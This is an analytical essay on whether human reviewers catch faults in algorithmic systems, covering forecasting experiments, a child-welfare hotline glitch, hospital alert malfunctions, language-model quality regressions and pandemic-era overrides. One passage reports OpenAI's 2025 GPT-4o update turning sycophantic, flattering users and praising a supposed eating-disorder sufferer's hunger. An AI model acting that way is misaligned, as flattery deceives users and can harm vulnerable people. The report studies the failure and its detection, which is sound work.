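In their second experiment, the researchers tested warnings on cases with unusual values, endorsements on cases with normal values, and a combination of the two. Warnings reduced participants' average distance from the best prediction by 35%, endorsements by 28% and the combination by 49%. Endorsements probably help because people otherwise change many predictions that need little or no change. The messages also worked in a third experiment, where some cases were only slightly outside the range of the training data.

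These results are much better than those Peters and Scharlau got from a general instruction to be sceptical, perhaps because the messages told people which cases to be sceptical about. But the messages depend on software that can recognise unusual inputs. A fault that produces wrong but normal-looking values would trigger no warning, and the software might even endorse the case. The software could miss concept drift in the same way.

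Business forecasters also seem to adjust ordinary predictions too readily. Fildes and colleagues (2009) studied demand forecasts at four supply-chain companies and found that small adjustments tended to make the forecasts less accurate, while larger ones tended to improve them. One possible reason is that staff make large changes when they know something specific, such as a coming promotion, and small ones when a number just looks wrong to them.

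### New products at a car-parts retailer

Specific knowledge also helped the merchants mentioned earlier, whose changes raised profit only for newer products. They worked at the head office of an American car-parts retailer and decided what its stores sold. The retailer's software recommended dropping products that sold poorly, but the merchants rejected more than half of its recommendations. *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) compared stores that followed the merchants' decisions with randomly chosen stores that followed the software instead. The trial lasted 12 months and involved more than 30,000 products.

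The merchants' overrides lowered profitability by 5.77% overall but produced a gain of more than 23% on products new to the market, according to *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?*, an account from Kushwaha's own university, George Mason. The overall effect was negative because most of the products were no longer new, and the software did better on those.

The advantage on new products persisted under several changes to the analysis, including different assumptions about the cost of holding stock. It was much smaller without the most extreme 2% of results, so a few cases probably accounted for much of it.

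Merchants could make up for a new product's lack of past sales data. While a car is under warranty, its owner usually gets replacement parts through a dealer, who buys them from the manufacturer. Manufacturers therefore learn which parts are selling before ordinary retailers do, and merchants said in interviews that they regularly exchanged such information with suppliers.

The merchants' success is good evidence that people have information that a model lacks. It is weaker evidence that they recognise when a model cannot handle a case, since they also overrode it on many older products, at a loss. The retailer does not need them to recognise this, because it knows which products are new and can let merchants decide only on those. Kesavan and Kushwaha suggested a similar division, with merchants choosing which products to carry and the software deciding which stores should stock them. Such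 a rule works only when the company can identify the unfamiliar kind of case in advance, so it does not work for a novel failure.

### Language models that also react to change

*AI Agents for Inventory Control* (Baek, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that can, to some extent, reason about a situation missing from its data, which defenders of human review often assume software can't do. In a classroom, 69 people played a game in which they ordered stock for a clothing product, using real sales figures from the retailer H&M. They earned money on each item sold and paid for any stock left over at the end of each period.

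A standard formula recommended an order each time. It used the average and spread of all past demand, so it adapted slowly when demand changed. It also assumed that deliveries arrived on schedule and kept counting lost orders as stock on the way. In one version of the game, players saw only this recommendation before ordering. In another, they also saw a language model's proposed order and its written reasons. In a third, the language model placed the orders and players could give it advice every four periods.

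The researchers scored each result as a share of the profit from meeting all demand with no stock left over.

| Who placed the order | Average score |
|---|---|
| Formula alone | 0.376 |
| Person who saw the formula's order | 0.466 |
| Language model that saw the formula's order | 0.482 |
| Person who saw both recommendations | 0.534 |
| Language model with occasional advice from a person | 0.464 |

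A person added 0.090 to the formula's score and a language model added 0.106. Together they added 0.158, which is more than either added alone but less than the 0.196 they would have added if their contributions had not overlapped.

Baek and colleagues found that people and language models improved on the formula in the same ways, by reacting to changes in demand, using what they knew about fashion seasons and working out that an order was missing. In a game about a blazer, for example, in summer players tended to order less than the language model proposed, and as autumn approached they tended to order more. In the later periods of another game, when the model had sometimes failed to notice missing orders, players ordered more than it proposed. Occasional advice did not produce the same benefit, so people seem to have helped mainly by checking each order.

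An average gain does not prove that anyone did better than both the language model and their own unaided play. Weak players might simply have copied the model while strong ones ignored it. Nobody played the same game both ways, so the researchers derived a minimum from the spread of scores. Let F_a(t) be the share of people for whom the better of their own score without the language model and the model's score is no higher than t. Let F_b(t) be the share who score no higher than t when they use the model's advice. Then, for any t,

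share of people who gain ≥ F_a(t) − F_b(t)

For example, if 70% of people could reach at most 0.5 without combining the two, but only 30% score 0.5 or less when they do, at least 40% must have gained. Using the value of t that gave the largest difference, Baek and colleagues estimated minimums of 30% to 60% in the three games. The lower figures are weak evidence, though, because each comes from comparing groups of only about 20 people, and the largest difference between two such groups will often be well above zero by chance.

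The researchers also ran the formula and language models without people on 1,320 inventory problems. Review by a language model involved the same trade-off as review by a person. When demand was stable, letting Gemini 3 Flash override the formula lowered the score from 0.802 to 0.771, partly because the model sometimes treated random variation as a lasting change. When demand was rising steadily, overrides raised the score from 0.626 to 0.761. If these were the only two situations, overrides would raise the average score as long as demand was rising for more than about 19% of products. The gain was larger when delivery times were unpredictable and a quarter of orders never arrived, with the score rising from 0.154 to 0.385.

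These results are evidence against the claim that only people can handle novelty. Given only the same figures and product descriptions as the players, the language model Gemini 3 Flash corrected the formula about as well as they did, and newer models have since surpassed it. Simpler software might also have achieved part of the gain, since the formula had no statistical test for a change in demand. Baek and colleagues acknowledge that one could add such tests, but think it would be difficult to cover every possibility with a single method.

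People still raised the score after the language model had given its advice, so the experiment supports having a second judge whose errors differ from the first's, though that judge need not always be a person. A person's more distinctive contribution is information the software hasn't been given, such as the merchants' conversations with suppliers, although a company could pass some of that to a language model too. The changes in these games were also visible in the figures that the players and the language model shared. If a fault had corrupted the sales figures, both could have mistaken it for a real change in demand.

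## Faults in working systems and who noticed them

Laboratory experiments can't measure how long a fault lasts in a system people use every day, or whether the people who notice it can get it repaired. That evidence comes from organisations that discovered a fault and then reconstructed what had happened.

### Wrong scores at a child-welfare hotline

Call workers at Allegheny County's hotline decide which reports of possible child abuse or neglect warrant a visit from an investigator. In August 2016 the county began showing the workers a risk score from 1 to 20. One model predicts whether the authorities will place a child outside the home, and another predicts whether someone will report the child again. The screen shows the highest score that either model gives any child in the case. A placement score of 18 or more triggers a "mandatory" flag, and a worker needs a supervisor's approval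 to close a flagged call without an investigation.

In the glitch, faulty database queries fed false zeros into the models, which could make a family with a long history look like one with none. De-Arteaga and colleagues compared the scores that workers saw up to December 2017 with scores recalculated later from the correct inputs.

Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, workers screened in almost 60% of those whose score was too low and about 30% of the rest. Their choices seem to have been sensible, since investigators who visited the families opened a case for more than half of those whose scores were too low, compared with 15% of the others. Workers also screened out 43% of calls with a flag that the correct score would not have triggered, modestly more than the 34% they screened out among all flagged calls.

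### Correcting scores without suspecting them

A worker could produce these results without ever suspecting that a score was wrong, simply by giving some weight to other evidence. Suppose a worker rates each call from the caller's account and the family's records, averages that rating with the displayed score, and screens the call in if the average is above 14. Two calls display a score of 13. The first score is correct and the worker also rates the call 13, so the average is 13 and the worker closes the call. The second score should have been 17 and the worker rates the call 17, so the average is 15 and the worker screens it in.

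The same rule would explain why workers seemed to miss most scores that were too high. They screened in these calls about as often as correctly scored ones, except in the highest range, where they screened in fewer. Under the rule, a worker closes a call that displays 13 whether its correct score is 13 or 9, so the error doesn't change the decision. If a call displays 19, the worker screens it in when that score is correct but closes it when the correct score is 9, because the average is then 14. Even so, workers sent investigators to about 30% of the families whose scores were too high but in the 11–15 range.

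Workers may also have ignored many scores. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, studied transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that the caseworkers disregarded middling scores and paid attention to extreme ones. A worker who ignores a middling score, such as 13, can't be misled by it but is also unlikely to notice if it is wrong.

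In Allegheny County, among calls that deserved a mandatory flag, workers screened in roughly the same share whatever score they saw, even when the placement score was more than 12 points too low. They screened in 58% of such calls before the county introduced the tool and 71% afterwards. This result looks almost too good, since it would be odd if a misleadingly low score helped workers more than having no score. The groups with very low scores may have been small, so chance may have played a part.

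Another possible explanation is that the recalculated scores used updated information about the adults in each case, such as who the suspected perpetrator was. If investigations produced some of those updates, a few calls may have received a high "correct" score because a worker had screened them in. De-Arteaga and colleagues think these updates probably affected the scores less than the false zeros did.

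### Why nobody at the hotline raised the alarm

De-Arteaga and colleagues reported in a second analysis, published in 2022, that the county eventually discovered the glitch. In their first paper, they suggested that call workers might have detected it if the screen had shown the inputs behind each score, which implies that the workers did not detect it. They also warned that workers might have trusted the displayed inputs and stopped checking the original records.

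Most of the wrong scores were close to the right ones, so the errors were often hard to notice. Staff also overrode the tool so often that an override did not clearly indicate a fault. Allegheny County's *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019) reports that staff followed 61% of the flags between December 2016 and November 2018. Independent researchers found that workers disagreed with the scores about a third of the time, according to Medical Xpress (2022).

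If one flag in five was false, the false flags would have raised the overall override rate from about 32% to 34%, based on the rates in the first study. Detecting that rise would take about 2,700 flagged calls, by the formula given earlier for pooled complaints. The whole study covered 11,802 calls, flagged or not.

Workers also had reasons to override the score that were unrelated to any fault. In GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), one worker dismisses a prison term from ten years ago as irrelevant to a family's present situation. A supervisor who approved such an override would have no reason to check the database.

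### What later studies of the hotline add

The reviewers in Allegheny worked in favourable conditions. They had the full records as well as the score, and they had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues think both probably helped, and ask whether workers hired later would do as well. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022) confirms that workers compensated for scores that were too low, and finds no evidence that this ability depended on experience. That is mildly reassuring about new recruits, but the finding is about experience on the job, which is not the same as having worked without the tool.

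The 2022 regression analysis by De-Arteaga and colleagues is slightly less favourable to human review than their first paper. They still found that workers overrode wrong recommendations in most cases, but they also found a small automation bias where closing a call required a supervisor's approval. The extra step may have discouraged some workers from acting on their doubts.

Both papers compare their results with a study of Maryland courts by Bushway and colleagues (2012), in which human errors had produced wrong sentencing recommendations. Judges tended to discount mistakenly high recommendations but go along with mistakenly low ones for violent offences. Call workers did nearly the opposite and were better at catching scores that were too low. People may most readily correct errors that could lead to the mistake they fear more, which for a call worker is leaving a child in danger. If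 so, a fault that pushes outputs in the other direction could last longer.

Correcting individual calls also did not reveal who was affected by most of the errors. At most scores, workers screened in Black and white children at different rates. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* attributes these differences partly to a link between race and exposure to the glitch. Even a worker with good judgment could not have seen that link while handling one call at a time.

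It is harder to say whether workers improved decisions overall. In *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"*, Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) first calculated that, by the tool's own measure of success, the tool alone would have been right for 51.0% of children and workers using it for 46.5%. The researchers had not noticed that an identifier in their data sometimes counted the same child more than once until county staff who knew the records told them and recommended a different dataset. With the new data, the figures changed to 48.4% for the tool and 50.4% for the workers, and the researchers withdrew their conclusion about which was more accurate.

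### Hospital alerts that went quiet

Hospitals have better records of how long a fault can last. In *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*, Wright, Hickman and colleagues (2016) investigated four faults in the software that reminds doctors about tests and drugs at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. The reminders followed hand-written rules, but a model that learns from examples would depend on the same kinds of patient data and could fail in similar ways when a hospital changes its codes. Wright and colleagues estimated how many reminders were missing or extra by comparing the actual number with a forecast based on normal periods.

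| Reminder | Cause of the fault | Duration | Effect | How people found it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thyroid test for patients on the heart drug amiodarone | The drug's code changed but the rule did not | November 2009 to February 2013 | About 9,800 missing alerts | By chance, in a demonstration |
| Lead test for two-year-olds | Someone added two conditions to the rule, apparently by accident | 850 days | About 177,000 missing alerts | Researchers' graphs of past alerts |
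| Reminders across the whole system | A software upgrade | A few days | About 859,000 extra alerts | Many users reported it at once |
| Drugs to prevent clots in heart patients | An outside drug-classification service failed | 19 days | About 70,000 extra alerts | Users reported it almost immediately |

The upgrade's effects were obvious. The record of a healthy two-month-old boy, for instance, filled with suggestions that he have a mammogram and a cholesterol test. Missing reminders were easier to overlook, because a doctor who remembers the thyroid test doesn't need the reminder, and one who forgets it has no cue that anything is missing.

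The amiodarone fault was also gradual. Patients already taking the drug kept the old code, so their reminders continued. The rule did not apply to new patients until they had taken the drug for a year, so the fault had no visible effect in the first year. Reminders then declined slowly as new patients replaced old ones. Nobody noticed for more than three years, until one of the researchers tried to show the reminder to colleagues using test patients in February 2013 and it failed to appear. The hospital fixed the fault the next day.

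That discovery led the researchers to plot the history of all 201 active reminders, and they immediately saw the gap in lead tests. By then the reminder had been working again for more than a year. Someone had removed the two stray conditions in 2011 without recording it, so it is unclear whether anyone had noticed the fault. Reminders for children aged one, three and four had continued throughout, which may have made the missing ones harder to notice.

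Faults that users noticed quickly were not always fixed quickly. Users reported the unnecessary suggestions of anti-clotting drugs almost at once, but the hospital's teams took 19 days to trace the cause to the outside service and fix it. Wright and colleagues were surprised that users often knew about faults that the software developers and the people in charge of patient safety were mostly unaware of.

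### How hospitals learn of faults

Wright and colleagues also surveyed 29 chief medical information officers, the doctors who oversee a hospital's clinical software. All but two had experienced at least one such fault. Twenty-four had learned of faults from users, nine from ongoing tests and six from reports on the system's performance. The sample was small and the officers volunteered to take part, so the survey can't give a reliable rate of such faults for American hospitals.

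A larger collection of faults also suggests that users are important for finding them. Wright, Ai and colleagues (2017), in *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions*, analysed 68 faults at 14 sites. Users reported 37 of them, and people found another 17 by examining how often alerts had appeared. In 33 cases an alert appeared when it shouldn't have, and in 18 it didn't appear when it should have. At one hospital, an outside service that advised on scans stopped sending results for four days, and alerts fell from over 1,000 a day to zero. Nobody complained, and the hospital learned of the failure only from an automatic check on the number of alerts.

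These figures don't measure how often users notice faults, because they include only faults that someone discovered. Suppose a hospital has 50 faults that produce extra alerts, of which users notice 90%, and 50 that suppress alerts, of which users notice 10%. Users will find 45 faults that produce extra alerts but only five that suppress them. If the hospital has no other way of finding faults, its records will show that users found every known fault and that missing alerts are rare, although users missed half the faults. Wright and colleagues reduced this bias by searching the alert histories of several organisations themselves, but some of their cases still came from the memories of staff.

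More than half of the 68 faults had been present since the hospital introduced the alert. An analyst looking for a sudden change in the number of alerts would miss these faults, and staff would never have seen the alert work properly. More recent work suggests that such faults are still common. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* reports that similar patterns tend to recur across healthcare organisations. *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) describes nine more cases, again with both unnecessary and missing alerts.

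### Complaints that nobody read

Users may recognise a fault and write it down without anyone reading what they wrote. When doctors at the hospital group Partners HealthCare dismissed an alert, they could type a reason. The group kept these comments for audits and did not normally act on them. A student researcher reviewing them happened to notice how angry some were, which led to a systematic study, *Cranky comments* (Aaron, McEvoy and colleagues, 2018).

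They examined the 120 rules that had drawn at least ten comments over nearly two years. Sixty-two rules were broken and 13 more left out something important, so 75 of the group's 282 active rules, or 27%, had a fault that doctors' comments could reveal. One rule recommended a beta blocker, a type of heart drug, for patients who were already taking one called carvedilol. The software had filed carvedilol under a different class of drugs, and doctors had repeatedly pointed out that their patients were on it. Another rule warned of low potassium whenever the laboratory entered a word instead of a number, for example because the blood sample was damaged. After the group corrected that rule, its weekly alerts fell from 977 to 474.

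Ranking rules by the share of alerts that drew a comment was no better than chance at identifying the broken ones. When the researchers instead ranked them by the share of comments containing words or punctuation that suggested irritation, 16 of the top 20 rules had a fault, compared with about 12 in a random 20. Counting complaints can still help detect a change in one system over time, as in the earlier calculations. But a rule that has been broken since its first day has no normal period for comparison, so somebody has to read the comments.

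Partners HealthCare now sends all the comments every day to the team in charge of alerts. Doctors had already used them to report many of the faults, but nobody who could change the rules was reading them.

### The flattering update to GPT-4o

In April 2025 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released a faulty update to its language model GPT-4o despite warnings from its own reviewers. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports one example in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations, and ChatGPT praised the user's hunger.

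According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had done well in the company's standard evaluations, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers, who talk to each new model before release, said that its behaviour felt slightly off. They had not identified sycophancy as the problem, and OpenAI had no specific test for it. The company decided that the favourable results outweighed the testers' impressions.

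The favourable results were weaker evidence than they appeared. OpenAI had trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it believes these ratings helped make the model too agreeable. The trial with users also relied partly on such ratings. A model that has learned to please people will probably do well in a test of whether it pleases them, even if it has become worse in other ways. The testers were valuable because they judged the model by a different standard.

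OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, users' feedback and internal signals had shown that something was wrong. The company changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports 500 million weekly users, so the fault reached many people even though it lasted only a few days. OpenAI could fix it quickly partly because it had a working version to restore, whereas the Boston hospital had to find out why an outside service had failed.

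The case supports listening to testers, but one correct warning doesn't show how often such warnings are wrong. Suppose 10 of every 100 updates are seriously flawed, and testers feel uneasy about 80% of the flawed ones and 30% of the others. They will raise doubts about eight flawed updates and 27 good ones. Cancelling all 35 would waste the 27 good ones, but it might be worth testing all 35 for another week to catch the eight flawed ones. OpenAI has since said it will block a release based on testers' judgments even when its measurements look good.

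### Users who noticed that Claude had got worse

In early August 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude language models began to complain of a decline in quality that the company had not found in its own tests. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) explains that the first complaints were hard to tell apart from the normal variation in feedback, and that the company began to investigate in late August as they became more frequent and persistent. On 12 September, Anthropic's incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), announced that engineers had found the causes and taken steps to address them.

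Three separate faults affected the systems that run the models. One sent some requests to the wrong servers and affected 16% of requests to the model Sonnet 4 in the worst hour, according to InfoQ (2025). Another corrupted some outputs, and the third was an error in a compiler, the software that translates a program into instructions for a chip. Because each fault caused different symptoms on different machines, engineers could not identify a single cause from the complaints. A rise in complaints can show that something is wrong, but engineers still have to work out whether there is one fault or several.

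Willison's blog post about the same report, *A postmortem of three recent issues*, quotes Anthropic's explanation of why its evaluations missed the decline. One reason was that Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. A test that scores only the final answer will miss an error that the model later corrects, much as reviewers who quietly fix bad outputs can hide a fault from anyone who monitors final decisions. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback, so engineers could not easily examine the failures people described.

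Similar problems returned in 2026, this time in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes:

- On 4 March the company reduced how much the model reasoned by default, to make it faster. It reversed this on 7 April, after users said they preferred better answers.
- On 26 March it introduced a bug that repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for over an hour, which made the model forgetful. It fixed this on 10 April.
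- On 16 April it added an instruction to keep answers short, which made the model worse at programming. It withdrew this on 20 April.

Anthropic made the first change as a deliberate trade-off and later regretted it, so only the other two involved effects it had not foreseen. Several human and automated reviewers had approved the code containing the memory bug, and it had passed the company's tests. Staff who used the product had less chance to notice the bug because two unrelated changes hid it in many of the sessions where they might have seen it. Anthropic has since said that more of its staff will use exactly the same version as the public.

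Anthropic says specific examples from users enabled it to find and fix the problems. Complaints also prompted the investigation that uncovered the third fault, but engineers found it by running a wider set of evaluations, removing one instruction at a time. One evaluation showed a 3% drop in performance. If this meant that the share of successful tasks fell from 80% to 77%, someone would need about 1,100 tasks to detect the drop reliably, or 110 working days at ten tasks a day. An individual programmer would have had little chance of recognising it in four days.

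Software may also take over some of the reviewers' work. Anthropic later gave the faulty code, along with the related code needed to understand it, to its model Opus 4.7, which found the memory bug that the previous version, Opus 4.6, had missed. This was a test on a known bug, so it doesn't show how many false alarms Opus 4.7 would raise on ordinary code.

### Faults that never reach the record

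In these cases, users noticed unwanted or strange outputs within days and a general decline in quality within weeks, but missing outputs could go unnoticed for years. The excess sepsis alerts that nurses in Michigan received were therefore the kind of fault that people are best at noticing. The Allegheny hotline is harder to classify, because workers reduced the harm from wrong scores but, as far as the evidence shows, did not identify the fault that caused them.

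All of this evidence comes from organisations that found a fault and were willing to discuss it. De-Arteaga and colleagues remark that such glitches are not unusual, but that organisations rarely admit to them. OpenAI and Anthropic wrote their own accounts, and both faced public complaints. A company whose model had silently become worse for a small group of customers would face less pressure to investigate and might have nothing to publish. In Health Data Management's *Malfunctions are common with clinical decision support systems*, David Bates, one of the researchers in Boston, calls the known faults in hospital alerts the tip of an iceberg. He may well be right, though nobody can count the faults that remain hidden.

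People affected by a hidden fault usually have no way to discover it. One hospital in the collection of 68 cases relied on a staff member to switch on a flu vaccine reminder each year. In two years that person was on leave and the reminder never appeared. A patient who missed a vaccine as a result would not have known that the software should have prompted the doctor to offer it. In Allegheny County, families and their lawyers were not allowed to know the families' scores, according to an Associated Press investigation published by the Pulitzer Center. A family visited because of a false flag could not have asked the county to check it.

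## Human intervention during the COVID-19 pandemic

The faults in hospital reminders and language models each affected a single organisation's system, whereas the pandemic changed the data reaching a great many models within a few weeks. In some places people then stopped a model, changed its output or made their own forecasts. Researchers can treat this as a natural experiment because the pandemic, rather than an experimenter, caused the shift.

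### What a clean comparison would need

The gain from human intervention is the difference between two average losses:

gain = loss from the model alone − loss with human intervention

Defenders of human review predict that it helps more during a shift than before one, so a study has to measure its benefit in both periods. Suppose a company's buyers cut the average error in its orders by 2 units in a normal year and by 7 units in 2020. If nothing else about the orders changed, the shift accounts for 5 of those 7 units. A reduction of 7 units in both years would show that the buyers were better than the model, but not that they helped more during the shift.

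To calculate the gain, researchers need to know what the model would have done in every case that people changed, and what the outcome would have been. They also need to know what information the people and the model each had. People who beat a model because they saw newer data have done something useful, but the organisation could perhaps have given the model the same data. An organisation can also replace a poor model as well as override it, so a fair test would include a better model. None of the following studies meets all these conditions.

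### Sepsis alerts in 24 hospitals

The University of Michigan paused its sepsis alerts, and the pause is usually described as nurses catching a model that had failed. The letter *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, published in July 2021, says that the hospital had to deactivate the model because of "spurious alerting". Karandeep Singh, who co-wrote the letter, led the committee that made the decision. Four months later, Wong and colleagues, including Singh, published a count of alerts at 24 hospitals. They were more cautious, saying that a shift could have made the model less accurate but that they had not checked whether it did.

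The table gives their daily totals for all 24 hospitals, by the number of days since each hospital system's first COVID-19 case.

| Week starting | Patients | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 days before | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Day 0 | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| Day 7 | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| Day 14 | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| Day 21 | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| Day 35 | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

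Between the first row and day 21, the number of patients fell by 35% and the number of alerts rose by 43%. The cancelled operations, which kept many healthier patients away, can explain only part of the change. If none of the missing patients would have triggered an alert, alerts would have stayed at 953 a day and the share of patients with alerts would have risen to 14%. The other 410 alerts a day must have come from sicker patients arriving, the model overestimating patients' risk, or both.

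Many of the extra alerts could have been correct. Shappell, Klompas and colleagues (2023), in *Use of Electronic Clinical Data to Track Incidence and Mortality*, searched the records of five Massachusetts hospitals for sepsis caused by the coronavirus itself. These hospitals belong to one of the four systems that Wong and colleagues studied. From March to May 2020 they found 1,469 such patients, or 5.0% of admissions, in addition to 2,204 with presumed bacterial sepsis, so the virus increased the number of sepsis cases by about two-thirds. Over the whole study, patients with coronavirus sepsis typically stayed ten days, compared with three for patients without sepsis, so they made up a larger share of the people in hospital on any given day than of admissions.

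But a correct alert isn't always useful. Wong and colleagues point out that hospitals designed many of their sepsis procedures for bacterial infections. A nurse who received a correct alert about a patient with COVID-19 might have learned nothing new and been directed to a procedure that didn't suit the disease.

Some indirect evidence suggests that the model did become less accurate. In *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, Malcom summarises a study of more than 800,000 hospital visits between January 2020 and June 2022. The study found that the same model performed worse in hospitals with more sepsis and more patients with several illnesses. Many hospitals came to resemble these in spring 2020. But a difference between hospitals doesn't prove that the model's performance would change in the same way within a single hospital over time.

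The nurses probably reacted to the number of alerts rather than their accuracy. In the University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*, Singh says the nurses reported alerts at levels that "felt untenable". He also explains that the model scores patients from 0 to 100 by their percentage chance of developing sepsis in the next six hours, and that Michigan's threshold was 6. If the scores were accurate, 94% of patients with a score of 6 would not develop sepsis in that time. Nurses must therefore have been used to false alerts, and a few more would not have revealed a fault in the model.

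Heavy alert loads aren't unique to the pandemic either. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* evaluated the second version of the model on 227,091 hospital stays in four American health systems. The model ranked patients by risk fairly well, but most of these health systems would still face many alerts, few of them correct.

Pausing the alerts may have been the right decision even if the model was as accurate as before, because staff who can't respond to alerts don't benefit from them. It may also have delayed treatment for some patients. Wong and colleagues counted alerts rather than outcomes, so nobody can calculate the benefit of the pause. Researchers could have come closer to an estimate by comparing the model's scores with later diagnoses, or by comparing patients at Michigan with those at similar hospitals that left the alerts on.

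The episode shows that nurses' complaints can lead to action within about four weeks. Software that counted alerts, which would be similar to but simpler than the drift detectors researchers have tested on pandemic data, might have been somewhat faster. In the nine weeks ending with the week of the first case, 8.5% to 9.6% of patients in the 24 hospitals had an alert each day. The next week, 10.6% did. But a single hospital's figures would have varied more, and the software would have been no better than the nurses at telling whether the extra alerts were correct.

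### Safety stock at an online grocer

Retail offers a case in which researchers did estimate what would have happened without human intervention. Wang, Sanchez Rodrigues and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithm aversion during disruptions*, studied a distribution centre of an online grocer in Europe. Its software recommended an order for each product every day:

order = expected sales until delivery + safety stock − stock on hand or already ordered

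The *safety stock* is a reserve in case sales exceed the forecast. The software set it at a multiple of σ, the standard deviation of recent forecast errors. Suppose a product is forecast to sell 100 units before the next delivery, σ is 20, and 60 units are already in stock or on the way. To cover demand 95% of the time, the safety stock is 1.645 × 20, or about 33 units, and the order is 100 + 33 − 60 = 73 units. Purchasing managers could change the safety stock much more easily than the sales forecast. A manager who doubled the safety stock to 66 would have raised the order to 106.

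Wang and colleagues had daily records for 17 products in the year to September 2019 and 28 products in 2020. The records included managers' orders but not the software's recommendations, so the researchers reconstructed these. They inferred that the software calculated σ from the previous 30 days of errors, which matched an employee's description. Orders calculated this way fitted the managers' actual orders reasonably well before the pandemic. In 2020 the fit was so poor that a product's average order would have predicted the managers' orders better, and managers mostly ordered more than the reconstructed recommendation.

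Wang and colleagues take the poor fit as evidence that managers departed further from the algorithm. That is plausible, but the company could also have changed its software during 2020, in which case some of the apparent departures would be errors in the reconstruction.

The researchers estimated what following the algorithm would have achieved by replaying each year day by day. They calculated each order using only information available at the time, and had it arrive after the product's usual delivery time of one to 14 days. If a supplier had delivered only 70% of a manager's actual order, it also delivered 70% of the simulated order. They then subtracted the day's recorded sales, oldest stock first, and discarded anything past its shelf life. They counted a product as available if any stock was left at the end of the day.

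In 2020 the algorithm would have kept products available on about 93% of days, compared with about 84% under the managers. These levels are implied by the published difference of 8.9 percentage points, a relative increase of 10.6%. The algorithm would also have held about 2.3 fewer days' worth of stock and wasted two-thirds less. Managers seem to have kept too much of some products and too little of others, or ordered at the wrong times.

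Recorded sales understate demand when shelves are empty, which probably makes the algorithm look better than it is. Suppose customers wanted 150 packs of pasta on a day when the centre had 100. The centre sold all 100 and ran out, which counts as a failure by the managers. The simulation treats demand as 100, so an algorithm that stocked 110 packs ends the day with ten left. With the real demand of 150, it would have run out too. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that using sales in place of demand is a limitation. Panic buying would have made the problem worse in 2020.

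Another assumption may work against the algorithm. The simulation assumes that a supplier would have delivered the same share of the algorithm's order as it did of the manager's. If a supplier had only 100 packs and a manager ordered 200, half the order was delivered. An algorithm that ordered 120 would then receive 60 in the simulation, although the supplier could have sent 100.

The comparison with the previous year is also weaker than it looks. Wang and colleagues report no significant difference in availability before the pandemic, but their test ignored the pairing of each product's actual and simulated figures. Their paired comparison put the algorithm significantly ahead, by 3.3 points, so its lead grew by 5.6 points in 2020. Because there were so few products, the 95% confidence interval for this growth runs from roughly −1 to 12 points, assuming a misprint in one published interval.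 The products also changed, from only fresh fruit and vegetables to a mixture that included meat, drinks and toiletries. The study is better evidence that managers' changes did harm in 2020 than that they did more harm than usual.

Better software would have helped more than either the managers or the old algorithm. Wang and colleagues also tested a method that updates σ faster by giving more weight to the latest error:

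new σ² = (1 − β) · old σ² + β · (latest error)²

β is a number between 0 and 1, and 0.5 worked well. Suppose errors are usually 10 units and suddenly become 30. After one day, the 30-day method raises σ from 10 to only about 11, while the faster method with β = 0.5 raises it to 22. After five days, the estimates are about 15 and 30. The faster method increased availability by 16.2% compared with the managers, to about 98% of days. The managers were right that they needed larger reserves in a volatile year, but a simple formula set their size better.

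### Forecasts of American trade

Economic forecasters appear to have done better in the same year. Cook, Lusompa and Matschke, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, studied forecasts of growth in US imports and exports from 2019 to 2023. They compared the average forecast of three firms, J.P. Morgan, Barclays and IHS Markit, with forecasts from three statistical models that nobody adjusted. They took the firms' forecasts to be *hybrid*, meaning that a person adjusts a model's output.

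For the next quarter, the firms' forecasts were off by about 10 percentage points on average and the models' by about 15. Nearly all of the firms' advantage came from the five quarters between early 2020 and early 2021. If all of it did, their forecasts were closer by an average of nearly 20 points in those quarters. In other quarters, the models were about as accurate as the firms and sometimes more so. This fits the prediction of defenders of human review that it reduces accuracy little in ordinary times and improves it greatly in a rare event. Cook and colleagues also cite research on the financial crisis of 2008–10, in which judgment improved forecasts of the British economy.

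However, the forecasters had fresher data. Official trade figures come out about two months late, so in late May 2020 a model could use complete quarterly data only up to March. A bank's economist had lived through most of the next quarter and could read about closed ports and factories. Cook and colleagues chose this comparison because it reflects what each side would have had in practice. They report that the forecasters still did better after allowing for the delay, but by a much smaller margin.

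Averaging may also explain part of the advantage. If three forecasts are each off by 15 points on average and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the average of the three will be off by only about 12 points. The firms' errors were probably more correlated than that during the pandemic, and with a correlation of 0.9 the average would be off by 14.5 points. The three firms also did not start from the models they were compared with, so some of their advantage could come from better models rather than better judgment.

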